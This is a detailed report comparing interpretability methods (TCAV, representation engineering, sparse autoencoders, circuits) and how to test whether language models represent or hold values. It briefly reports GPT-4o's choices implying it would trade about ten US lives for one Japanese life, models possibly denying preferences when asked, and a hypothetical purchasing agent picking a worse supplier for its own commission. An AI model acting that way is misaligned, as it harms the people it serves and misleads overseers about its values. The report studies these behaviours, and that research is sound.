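# Mechanistic interpretability, representation engineering, TCAV and sparse autoencoders compared as ways to find and test concepts in neural networks

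## What the four methods look for inside a network

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining what happens inside them. A neural network is a program that learns from examples, and its internal state consists of long lists of unlabelled numbers. Four families of methods are meant to connect those numbers with concepts, which are properties a person can name or recognise in examples, such as stripes, formality or honesty. The four are testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), representation engineering, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and mechanistic interpretability. TCAV and the study of circuits began with image classifiers. Representation engineering and the current use of SAEs grew out of work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, where the concepts of interest include truthfulness, harm and power.

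### Activations, dot products and gradients

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and usually applies a simple non-linear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has an activation for every token at every layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result to it, so the vector for a token late in the network is the sum of everything the earlier layers contributed.

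Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an input produces the activation (3, 4), which can be drawn as an arrow that goes 3 to the right and 4 up and has length 5. Suppose also that the concept "stripes" corresponds to the direction (0.8, 0.6), an arrow of length 1. The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results: 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. This is how far the activation extends along the stripes direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, which gives 4.8 / (5 × 1) = 0.96. It depends only on the angle between the arrows, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

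The gradient concerns the output. Suppose the rest of the network computes its "zebra" output as twice the first number minus the second. The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each number grows, here (2, −1). Its dot product with the stripes direction is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so a small step along that direction raises the zebra output by the length of the step. Now change the output to three times the first number minus four times the second. The gradient becomes (3, −4) and the dot product is 0. The activation still reaches just as far along the stripes direction, yet the output no longer responds to it. A concept can be present in an activation without making any difference to what the network does. (In a real network the gradient also varies from one input to the next, because the later layers are not linear.)

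### From neurons to directions

Some concepts can be found in a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 and found many that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. They also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It doesn't seem to detect a feature that cats and cars share, since the images that activate it most contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make a network's connections very hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in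 large language models.

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on one of them. The classic example comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that early language models used to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", so the difference between "woman" and "man" works as a gender direction. The individual coordinates of such vectors have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply a linear transformation to the whole space and undo it in the next set of weights, and the model would behave identically even though the numbers in every position were different.

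Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a word for it. For example, a layer with two neurons can store three features in directions 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct reading. If the first and second features are present together, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and they interfere with each other, so each reads about 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present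 at once.

Elhage and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained toy networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. When the features were almost always present, the network gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important. A version without the ReLU never did this. The researchers were careful about what carries over to real networks. However, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features stored in superposition can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the network has to read them back linearly.

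### How far the linear picture holds

All of this assumes that features are directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues describe an activation as the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The features can be complicated functions of the input, but the activation must be a linear function of the features. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that different tools rely on different parts of this assumption. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to predict whether a concept is present, requires the concept to be linearly detectable. A sparse autoencoder requires the whole activation to be a sum of a few feature directions.

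A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis that networks represent concepts linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found linear representations of sentiment, refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and political perspective, mostly in open models that are now two or three years old. Both probing and intervention tend to work best in the middle layers. Nobody has fully explained why, since the existing theory covers only the last layer.

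Whether a concept looks linear can depend on how the researcher describes it. One group trained probes on a small language model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified stones as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes that classified them as belonging to the player to move or the opponent reached 99%. The model did have a linear representation of the board, which the first probes missed. The test data also matter. Word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in one collection solved fewer than 30% in a larger one.

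For this reason Lee and colleagues think it pointless to ask whether the hypothesis is true in general. They distinguish two versions. The strong version, that all features are linear directions, has counterexamples. The weak version, that some features are, is close to unfalsifiable because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim name the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and state whether the concept can merely be read from the activation or whether the network uses it to produce the output. A probe is evidence only that the concept can be read.

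The best-known counterexample to the idea that each concept is a single direction comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024). *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two older language models, arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent it. To test whether models use the circle to calculate, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of it to its average value. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles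 but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so finding a circle in a model is weak evidence that the model can calculate with it.

How much this weakens the hypothesis depends partly on wording. Engels and colleagues describe the circle as linear in one respect, because it lies in a flat plane within the activation space, and non-linear in another, because the plane has two dimensions and the simple picture allows only one. They also searched 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 and found few other shapes they could interpret, but they could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their search was weak. Lee and colleagues list further cases, including spirals for numbers and, in an older type of network, concentric shells for a token's position in a sequence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) seems about right in concluding that the strong claim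 is almost certainly false for transformers, but that directions still approximate some human concepts well enough to be useful.

A concept can also occupy a region that no single flat boundary can isolate. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as the set of examples it covers and ask when one flat boundary can separate that set from all other examples. If one rubber band were stretched around the concept's examples and another around the remaining examples, a single boundary would work only if the two enclosed areas did not touch. A cluster with other examples on every side fails this test, although several boundaries together can enclose it. If an example must fall on the right side of every boundary to count, even several boundaries cannot separate a ring from other examples in its middle. A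 concept that a linear method fails to find may therefore still be present in another shape.

### The four methods and how they nest

TCAV predates both the study of circuits and representation engineering. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) introduced it to measure how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters to a classifier's decision, such as "zebra". The usual tools at the time highlighted the important pixels in a single image, so people had to guess what those pixels had in common and whether the same pattern would appear in other images. TCAV takes a trained network, examples of the concept (about 30 images can be enough), random images for contrast, and images of the class in question. It returns a single score for the class, which is the share of its images for which a small step along the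 concept's direction, called the concept activation vector (CAV), raises the network's output for that class.

The study of circuits goes back to *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues asked how a network carries out its computations. They proposed that features connect through weights to form circuits, parts of the network that do a recognisable piece of work, and they read some of these directly from the weights. For the curve-detecting neurons, they also set all the weights by hand to match their account of the mechanism, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. Work on language models usually starts from a task the model can do. Researchers replace or remove activations to see which parts of the network the task depends on, then identify a small subset of the network and explain what each part does.

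Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named representation engineering in *Representation Engineering* and presented it as an alternative to circuits. They borrowed the contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by connections between individual neurons and another by patterns of activity across whole populations. They thought that starting at the top, with the patterns, would be a faster way to study something as broad as honesty. The method takes prompts that bring out different amounts of a concept, or that ask the model to do something and then not to do it. It produces a direction that can be used to measure how strongly the concept is present and to change the model's behaviour while it runs. Zou and colleagues cite linear probes, CAVs and earlier experiments in adding vectors to activations as forerunners.

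Researchers use sparse autoencoders when they have no list of concepts to start from. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and, in a separate group, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to language models. Both groups were motivated by superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. Older techniques for finding structure in unlabelled data could not recover all of those features, because they return at most one direction per dimension. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of units, called latents, from a very large number of unlabelled activations. Each latent has its own direction, and researchers infer what it might represent from the inputs that activate it.

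The four methods differ in kind. A CAV is the direction of a linear probe, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) classifies it under probing. Representation engineering uses similar directions and differs mainly in what it does with them. Sparse autoencoders are one tool within mechanistic interpretability, where their latents can serve as the parts of a circuit, though people also use the autoencoders alone.

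The term "mechanistic interpretability" is also used inconsistently. Sharkey and colleagues include probes and steering in it, and distinguish work that starts with a part of the network and looks for its role from work that starts with a role and looks for the part that performs it. Zou and colleagues use the term only for work on neurons and circuits. From here on, this report uses it narrowly, much as Zou and colleagues do, to mean tracing how a network computes something by intervening on its parts and identifying circuits.

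Researchers mix the methods freely. Engels and colleagues found their weekday circle by grouping the latents of a sparse autoencoder, located the individual days on it with a probe, and tested it by intervention. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a probe fitted directly to the activations worked slightly better than the one based on the autoencoder's latents. Two layers earlier, intervening with the direct probe had almost no effect on the model's answers, while the autoencoder-based probe still worked.

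## Turning a question about a model's values into a testable claim

Asking whether a language model values honesty could mean asking whether the model represents honesty internally, whether that representation affects what it writes, whether honesty guides its choices, or how the network computes those choices. Each of these four questions needs its own evidence. For example, a model can describe greed accurately without being greedy. To write a scene with Scrooge, a model has to work out what a miser would do, but the scene is poor evidence of how the model would behave if it managed someone's money.

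A value concept is a model's representation of what a value is, whether or not the model acts on that value. A held value is a priority that guides the model's choices across situations, including when nobody mentions the value and when it conflicts with another. A model needs only a value concept of greed to write Scrooge's scene.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a model represents greed, a researcher can train a linear probe on activations from greedy and non-greedy behaviour in some settings, such as business deals, and test it in others, such as sharing food. The claim gains support if the probe still separates the two, and does so better than a classifier that uses only the words and length of the text. If the probe's accuracy falls to chance, it had probably learned something specific to business deals. This result refutes the claim only for a linear representation at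 that layer. A model that can explain greed in unfamiliar cases must represent it somehow, so the informative finding is where and in what form it does so.

A network may not use a concept that a probe can read from it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) generated artificial images partly to test separately whether a classifier represented a concept and whether it used that concept in its prediction. This was possible because the researchers chose which concepts determined which class. With a language model, researchers have to intervene. Suppose they strengthen the greed direction while the model runs, and the characters in its stories begin to hoard. If random directions of the same length have no such effect, the concept affects the output. If nothing changes at any strength that leaves the text fluent, the claim fails for that direction and that kind of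 output. The kind of output matters because a direction that makes a fictional merchant greedier may not change how the model behaves as a purchasing agent.

Whether greed is one of a model's values depends on how the model behaves. A greedy model would take more than it needs even when the options are reworded, the task changes, nobody has mentioned greed, and taking more requires dishonesty or harms someone else. The claim fails if the model usually shares in such cases, or takes more only when a prompt tells it to play a ruthless trader. A single choice is weak evidence, because choices depend on expectations as well as preferences. For example, a greedy player who expects retaliation may share in every round except the last. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers preferences from games, therefore separates the utility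 of an outcome from the value of an action, which also depends on how the other player responds.

It makes sense to ask how the model computes greedy choices only if it makes some. An answer would identify the parts of the network involved, perhaps some that compare the payoffs and others that turn the comparison into a choice. It would also predict what happens when researchers replace the activations in those parts. Swapping in activations from a prompt with the payoffs reversed should reverse the choice. If the choice doesn't change, or if replacing activations in unrelated parts changes it just as much, the account is wrong or incomplete.

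### Schwartz's circle of values

Many researchers who test several values at once take their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. In order, they are universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for people close to oneself), conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. For example, *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who values achievement is more likely to value power as well, whereas self-direction conflicts with conformity. The paper compares directions inside models with a later version of the circle, which has 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between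 them, which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites.

Greed is not on the list, but it is closest to power, which includes control over resources and lies across the circle from universalism and benevolence. If a model held greed as a value the way people do, it should also tend to put status ahead of strangers' welfare. However, the circle describes how values go together in people, and a network trained on human writing could reproduce that pattern in its descriptions without acting on any of the values.

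The theory also comes with questionnaires, including the PVQ-40, in which respondents rate how much they resemble each of 40 short portraits, such as a person who thinks everyone in the world should be treated equally. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' answers with their decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. The models decided almost identically to one another, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, but the values they endorsed in the questionnaire matched those decisions only weakly. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), ten models gave more priority to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close by in concrete conflicts than on the PVQ-40, and less to abstract concerns. A model with good value concepts could also fill in the PVQ-40 as a character like Scrooge, without sharing his values. Questionnaire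 answers alone are therefore weak evidence of a held value.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

An internal direction can be evidence that a model holds a value only if the model's choices follow a stable pattern that the direction can predict. Those choices should stay consistent across wordings, contexts and conflicts between values. A minimal check is whether an option has the same utility under any label. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes this an axiom, so a model offered two copies of one option should pick each half the time.

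The main evidence that models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

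P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.32, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose x 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with 25% if the choices were random. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typos, relabelled the options or put software logs before the questions. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.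 Linear probes could predict the utilities from activations, so the models seem to represent the ranking, though this doesn't show that they use it to choose.

One disturbing result was that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was partly responsible. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries on two scales. A four-point scale without a neutral answer again produced a hierarchy, but on a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, the model chose that option for every pair. They also gave five models 180 opinion-survey questions. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often shifted the models' responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in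 the human data.

I think the neutral-option result is weaker than it looks.

A model trained to affirm that all lives have equal worth would choose "no preference" however it behaved elsewhere, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. Their method also allows for indifference, because a model without a preference often answers "A" whichever option is listed first, which averages to 50:50. The survey result is harder to dismiss because the order of the answers should not affect a stable opinion, although it concerns rating scales rather than choices between pairs.

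*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) later tested the pairwise choices themselves more strictly. The researchers took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying one property. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of it. Models compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and the researchers counted how often the share of wins never fell as the outcome improved. This was true of 59.5% of the series on average, ranging from 10.1% for a model without chat training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Larger models did not reliably score higher on the first test. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4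 Mini scored 54.1%, and reasoning raised both scores.

A series fails this test if it dips even slightly. Seven different numbers in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so 59.5% is far above chance. But a completely flat series also passes, and the curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect a lack of response to the improvements.

The surrounding task can also change a model's choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The choice was part of these writing tasks, whereas the software logs in the earlier robustness check were unrelated to it. In a test with 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another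 changed by a median factor of 2.47. With a change of that size, a model that trades ten lives for one in one context would trade about four, or about 25, for one in another. A priority that disappears during such tasks doesn't fit the definition of a held value, because people mostly use models for tasks of this kind. This applies even if a model writing a Reddit post is predicting what such a post would contain.

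A model may also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for those it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Language-model judges that did not see the promise favoured the piece written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Pieces written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models could do better. Pieces written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces written for no cause, so the models did respond to some consequences. These results are evidence against treating the rankings as goals that drive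 effort, though the rankings may still guide decisions about the outcomes themselves.

Together, the studies support the claim that models have coarse preferences that survive many changes of wording. They don't support precise rankings or exchange rates that hold in every context. If a direction represents a value the model holds, it should therefore predict choices between broad priorities in tasks other than those used to find it, but it need not reproduce an exchange rate.

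### Building the examples that define a concept

When researchers start from a named concept, the examples they choose determine what the resulting direction means. Here is a poorly chosen pair of examples for greed, followed by a corrected version.

| | Greedy | Not greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pair | "I want it all, and I'll crush anyone who gets in my way!" | "The committee met on Tuesday to review the minutes." |
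| Repaired pair | "Anna asked for most of the payment because she wanted more money." | "Anna asked for most of the payment because she did more work." |

The sentences in the bad pair differ in greed, anger, topic, length and grammatical person. A direction learned from a hundred such pairs could track any of these and still separate new pairs of the same kind perfectly. In the repaired pair, both sentences have twelve words, the same calm tone and the same request, and only the motive differs.

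One good pair isn't enough, because "money" appears only in the greedy sentence and the direction might just detect talk of money. Other pairs should involve food, water or credit for a discovery, and some should mention money in the non-greedy sentence. Researchers should also keep whole topics out of the training data. If a direction learned from payments and food still works on water rights, it is less likely to depend on vocabulary. It may still mix greed with a related concept such as unfairness, which is called entanglement. Pairs about unfairness without greed, such as a referee favouring a friend, help detect this.

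The choice of contrast matters too. In work on skin-cancer images, Nicolson and colleagues found that different negative examples could substantially change what a concept direction meant. Abootorabi and colleagues built about 26,000 examples, each pairing an answer that expresses a value with a neutral answer to the same question. A direction from such pairs might partly detect whether an answer expresses any value at all. Khan and colleagues instead used opposites, having GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with instructions to keep the content and length the same. For greed, the opposite would be generosity, and the direction would run from one to the other.

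A model told to write a clean pair may not produce one, so someone has to check the results. When Ajayi and colleagues reviewed their sets of seven versions, they found 35 that needed revision, some because more than one relevant property changed at once. They then tested whether another model could recover the intended order, and kept only 100 of 146 sets. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their analysis with paraphrased examples and with a fresh sample of 200 per value. A check that takes less work is to train a classifier on length and punctuation alone. If it can tell the two sides apart, a direction could also separate them without representing greed.

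Labels need the same care, because a text can mention greed, endorse it or show an agent acting on it, in any combination. "Greed is one of the seven deadly sins" only mentions it. "Taking whatever you can get is plain good sense" endorses it without using the word. A purchasing agent that picks a worse supplier to collect a commission for itself acts on greed, and may condemn greed in the same message. If all of these are labeled "greed", the direction will probably respond to the topic of greed. With separate labels, researchers can check whether it responds to the agent's choice of supplier when nobody mentions greed, and whether it does not respond to the sentence about deadly sins. Researchers should also record whose greed it is, since models often process and generate text about greedy people.

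Examples of acting on a value are the hardest to collect. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) criticises existing tests for bringing up the value in their prompts and for using multiple-choice answers, because both limit what the tests can reveal about open-ended conversation. A better example of greed would come from an ordinary purchasing task in which the commission is one detail among many and the prompt never mentions selfishness.

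## Testing a named concept with TCAV

TCAV is easiest to understand in an image classifier, where pictures of a concept are fairly easy to collect and the output is a score for a class such as "zebra".

### From examples to a score

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a classifier recognises zebras. They collect pictures of striped things, which need not be zebras or come from the network's training data, and a batch of random pictures. They choose a layer and run both sets through the network up to that point, which gives one activation per picture. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The CAV, written v, is the normal to this boundary: the vector at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side and scaled to length 1. (Some later versions use the difference in means instead.)

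Next come the zebra pictures. For a picture x, let a(x) be its activation at the chosen layer, and let h be the function by which the rest of the network turns that activation into the zebra logit, the raw score for the class before the network converts scores into probabilities. The directional derivative is the dot product of the gradient of h with the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

It gives the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activation moves a tiny distance towards stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive:

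TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Here is the calculation for a layer with two neurons, the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 |
| 3 | (−0.4, 0.1) | −0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.16 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.30 |

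Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75.

The score discards the size of the derivatives. If the third were −1.6 instead of −0.16, the score would still be 0.75, although the average derivative would fall from 0.12 to −0.24. A score of 1 means the effect has the same sign for every picture, but the effect could still be negligible. Kim and colleagues chose the count because it is easy to interpret, and noted that one could use a measure that includes magnitude. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) averages the derivatives. But averages are harder to compare between layers, because activations are longer in some layers than in others. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which studies systems that grade people speaking a second language, therefore scales each CAV by the average length of the activations in its layer.

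Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction has no consistent effect. They also halve the significance threshold (a Bonferroni correction) to reduce false positives. Later work often uses fewer runs, such as the 30 per concept in *E-TCAV* (2026).

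This test cannot detect whether the analyst chose the concept pictures badly, because every run uses the same ones. A significant result is also weak evidence that an effect is large. If scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run, the standard error over 500 runs is about 0.0045, and an average score of 0.52 would easily count as significant.

Related concepts often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To separate them, relative TCAV replaces the random pictures with pictures of the alternatives, for example by training a stripes classifier against dots and meshes. This largely cancels out what the textures have in common. A high relative score means that moving from dots and meshes towards stripes raises the zebra logit, which could happen because stripes raise it or because dots lower it.

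### What the original experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were expected: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others pointed to biases in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the classifiers' output for ping-pong balls was sensitive to race. Arms scored as important for dumbbells, which agreed with earlier visualisations of the dumbbell class that showed an arm holding the dumbbell. The significance test was also useful because it excluded a layer at which dots had received a high score for zebras.

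The researchers checked what their CAVs represented by sorting pictures with them. When they ranked pictures of stripes by cosine similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. The CAV had apparently captured the suits and ties in the example pictures, among other features.

None of this establishes that the scores are right, because nobody knows what GoogLeNet uses to recognise a zebra. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test case where they could determine roughly what a network was using. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom of each picture. For one network the word always matched the picture, and for the others they replaced some of the words with random ones. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy again. A network would do badly on this test if it had relied on the captions rather than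 the pictures.

For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture increased as the captions became less trustworthy, and the TCAV score rose with it. This is good evidence that the scores can track what a network uses, though the ground truth is approximate, because a network that does well without captions may still give them some weight when they are present.

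The same networks were also used to compare TCAV with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Fifty people recruited online used saliency maps to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study shows that saliency maps communicated this particular fact badly, but it doesn't show how well people would have interpreted TCAV scores, because the participants didn't see any.

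Kim and colleagues' test of a medical model suggests how TCAV could help to diagnose errors. The model grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (absent) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a high score. This offered a plausible explanation for a known error, since the model often graded mild cases as 2. After seeing the results, a doctor said she would want to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1.

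### Different layers can give opposite answers

Each CAV is computed for one layer, which the analyst has to choose. Nicolson and colleagues tested how much this choice matters using their artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The classifiers behind the CAVs recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer, so a missing concept does not explain the disagreement. In a network trained on photographs, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

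To find out how common such conflicts are, the researchers computed a consistency score. It is 1 if every layer with a significant result falls on the same side of the average for random CAVs, and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The score averaged 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for photographs. The layers were evenly split in only 5.5% of cases for the artificial images and 2.1% for photographs, but 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

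The conflicts between layers need not be errors. Nicolson and colleagues proved that CAVs in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers has a very particular form, which they consider unlikely in a real network. They suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, so the scores measure slightly different things. They advise testing several layers and drawing no conclusion when the results conflict. *GCAV* (2025) instead merges the CAVs from different layers into a global one, using a training objective that penalises variation in the scores between layers. This makes results easier to report, but agreement produced this way is not evidence that the layers represent the same thing.

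### When the label on a CAV is wrong

The same artificial images show what entanglement does to a score. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on images in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and another on images in which only triangles were ever red. Both had to recognise striped triangles. For the first network, only stripes and triangles had high scores in several layers. For the second, red did too. Yet the second network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set, whatever their colour, so it probably did not need red. Its CAV for red had come to point partly towards triangles. (A network that treated red as very slight extra evidence for a triangle would also get a high score, because the score ignores size.)

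The derivative is correct in such a case, because the output does respond to that direction, but it is a mistake to call the direction "red". Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts and checking that the pattern makes sense. Another remedy is to hold the second concept constant, as in the repaired pair of sentences about greed. For example, the classifier can be trained on red triangles against triangles of other colours. This fails if the two concepts always occur together, as they did in a third set of images, where the CAVs for red and triangle were almost identical.

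A CAV can also depend on the concept's position in the picture. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues detected this by mapping which regions of the image contribute most to the CAV. They also used deliberately position-biased examples to test whether a network is sensitive to location. For a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while CAVs for the same things on the right often had no significant effect. If the bias is accidental, the analyst can reduce it by flipping the example pictures at random.

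The clearest practical example of these problems is a study of skin cancer. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and tested concepts that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular streaks, as well as irrelevant ones, such as a ruler in the picture. The classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random skin images, and 60–75% accurate when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. The TCAV scores still looked convincing with either set, because they mostly agreed across layers and the irregular patterns raised the output for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

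The similarity check undermined this result. With the expert-labelled negatives, the CAVs for concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. The CAV for regular blood vessels was closest to the one for irregular blood vessels, probably because both had the same negative examples and so partly represented the presence of any blood vessels. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. The ruler classifiers were much more accurate, but the ruler appeared to make a melanoma diagnosis more likely at one layer and less likely at another. Scores that agree with experts, are statistically significant and are consistent across layers are therefore not enough unless the classifier is also accurate and its direction relates sensibly to those of neighbouring concepts.

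Better training of CAVs can help when examples are scarce or noisy. *LG-CAV* (2024) uses language to guide this training and reports that TCAV scores for concepts and their closely related classes rose in nine image models, from 76% to 96% in one of them. Higher scores are an improvement only if the network relies on the concept, which is what TCAV is normally used to find out.

### Why the score varies between runs

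Two analysts who use the same network and the same concept pictures can still get different scores, because they draw different random pictures. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of scores of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, which would lead to different conclusions. They proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the directional derivatives falls at the same rate, and experiments on image, tabular, text and combined image-text data confirmed the pattern.

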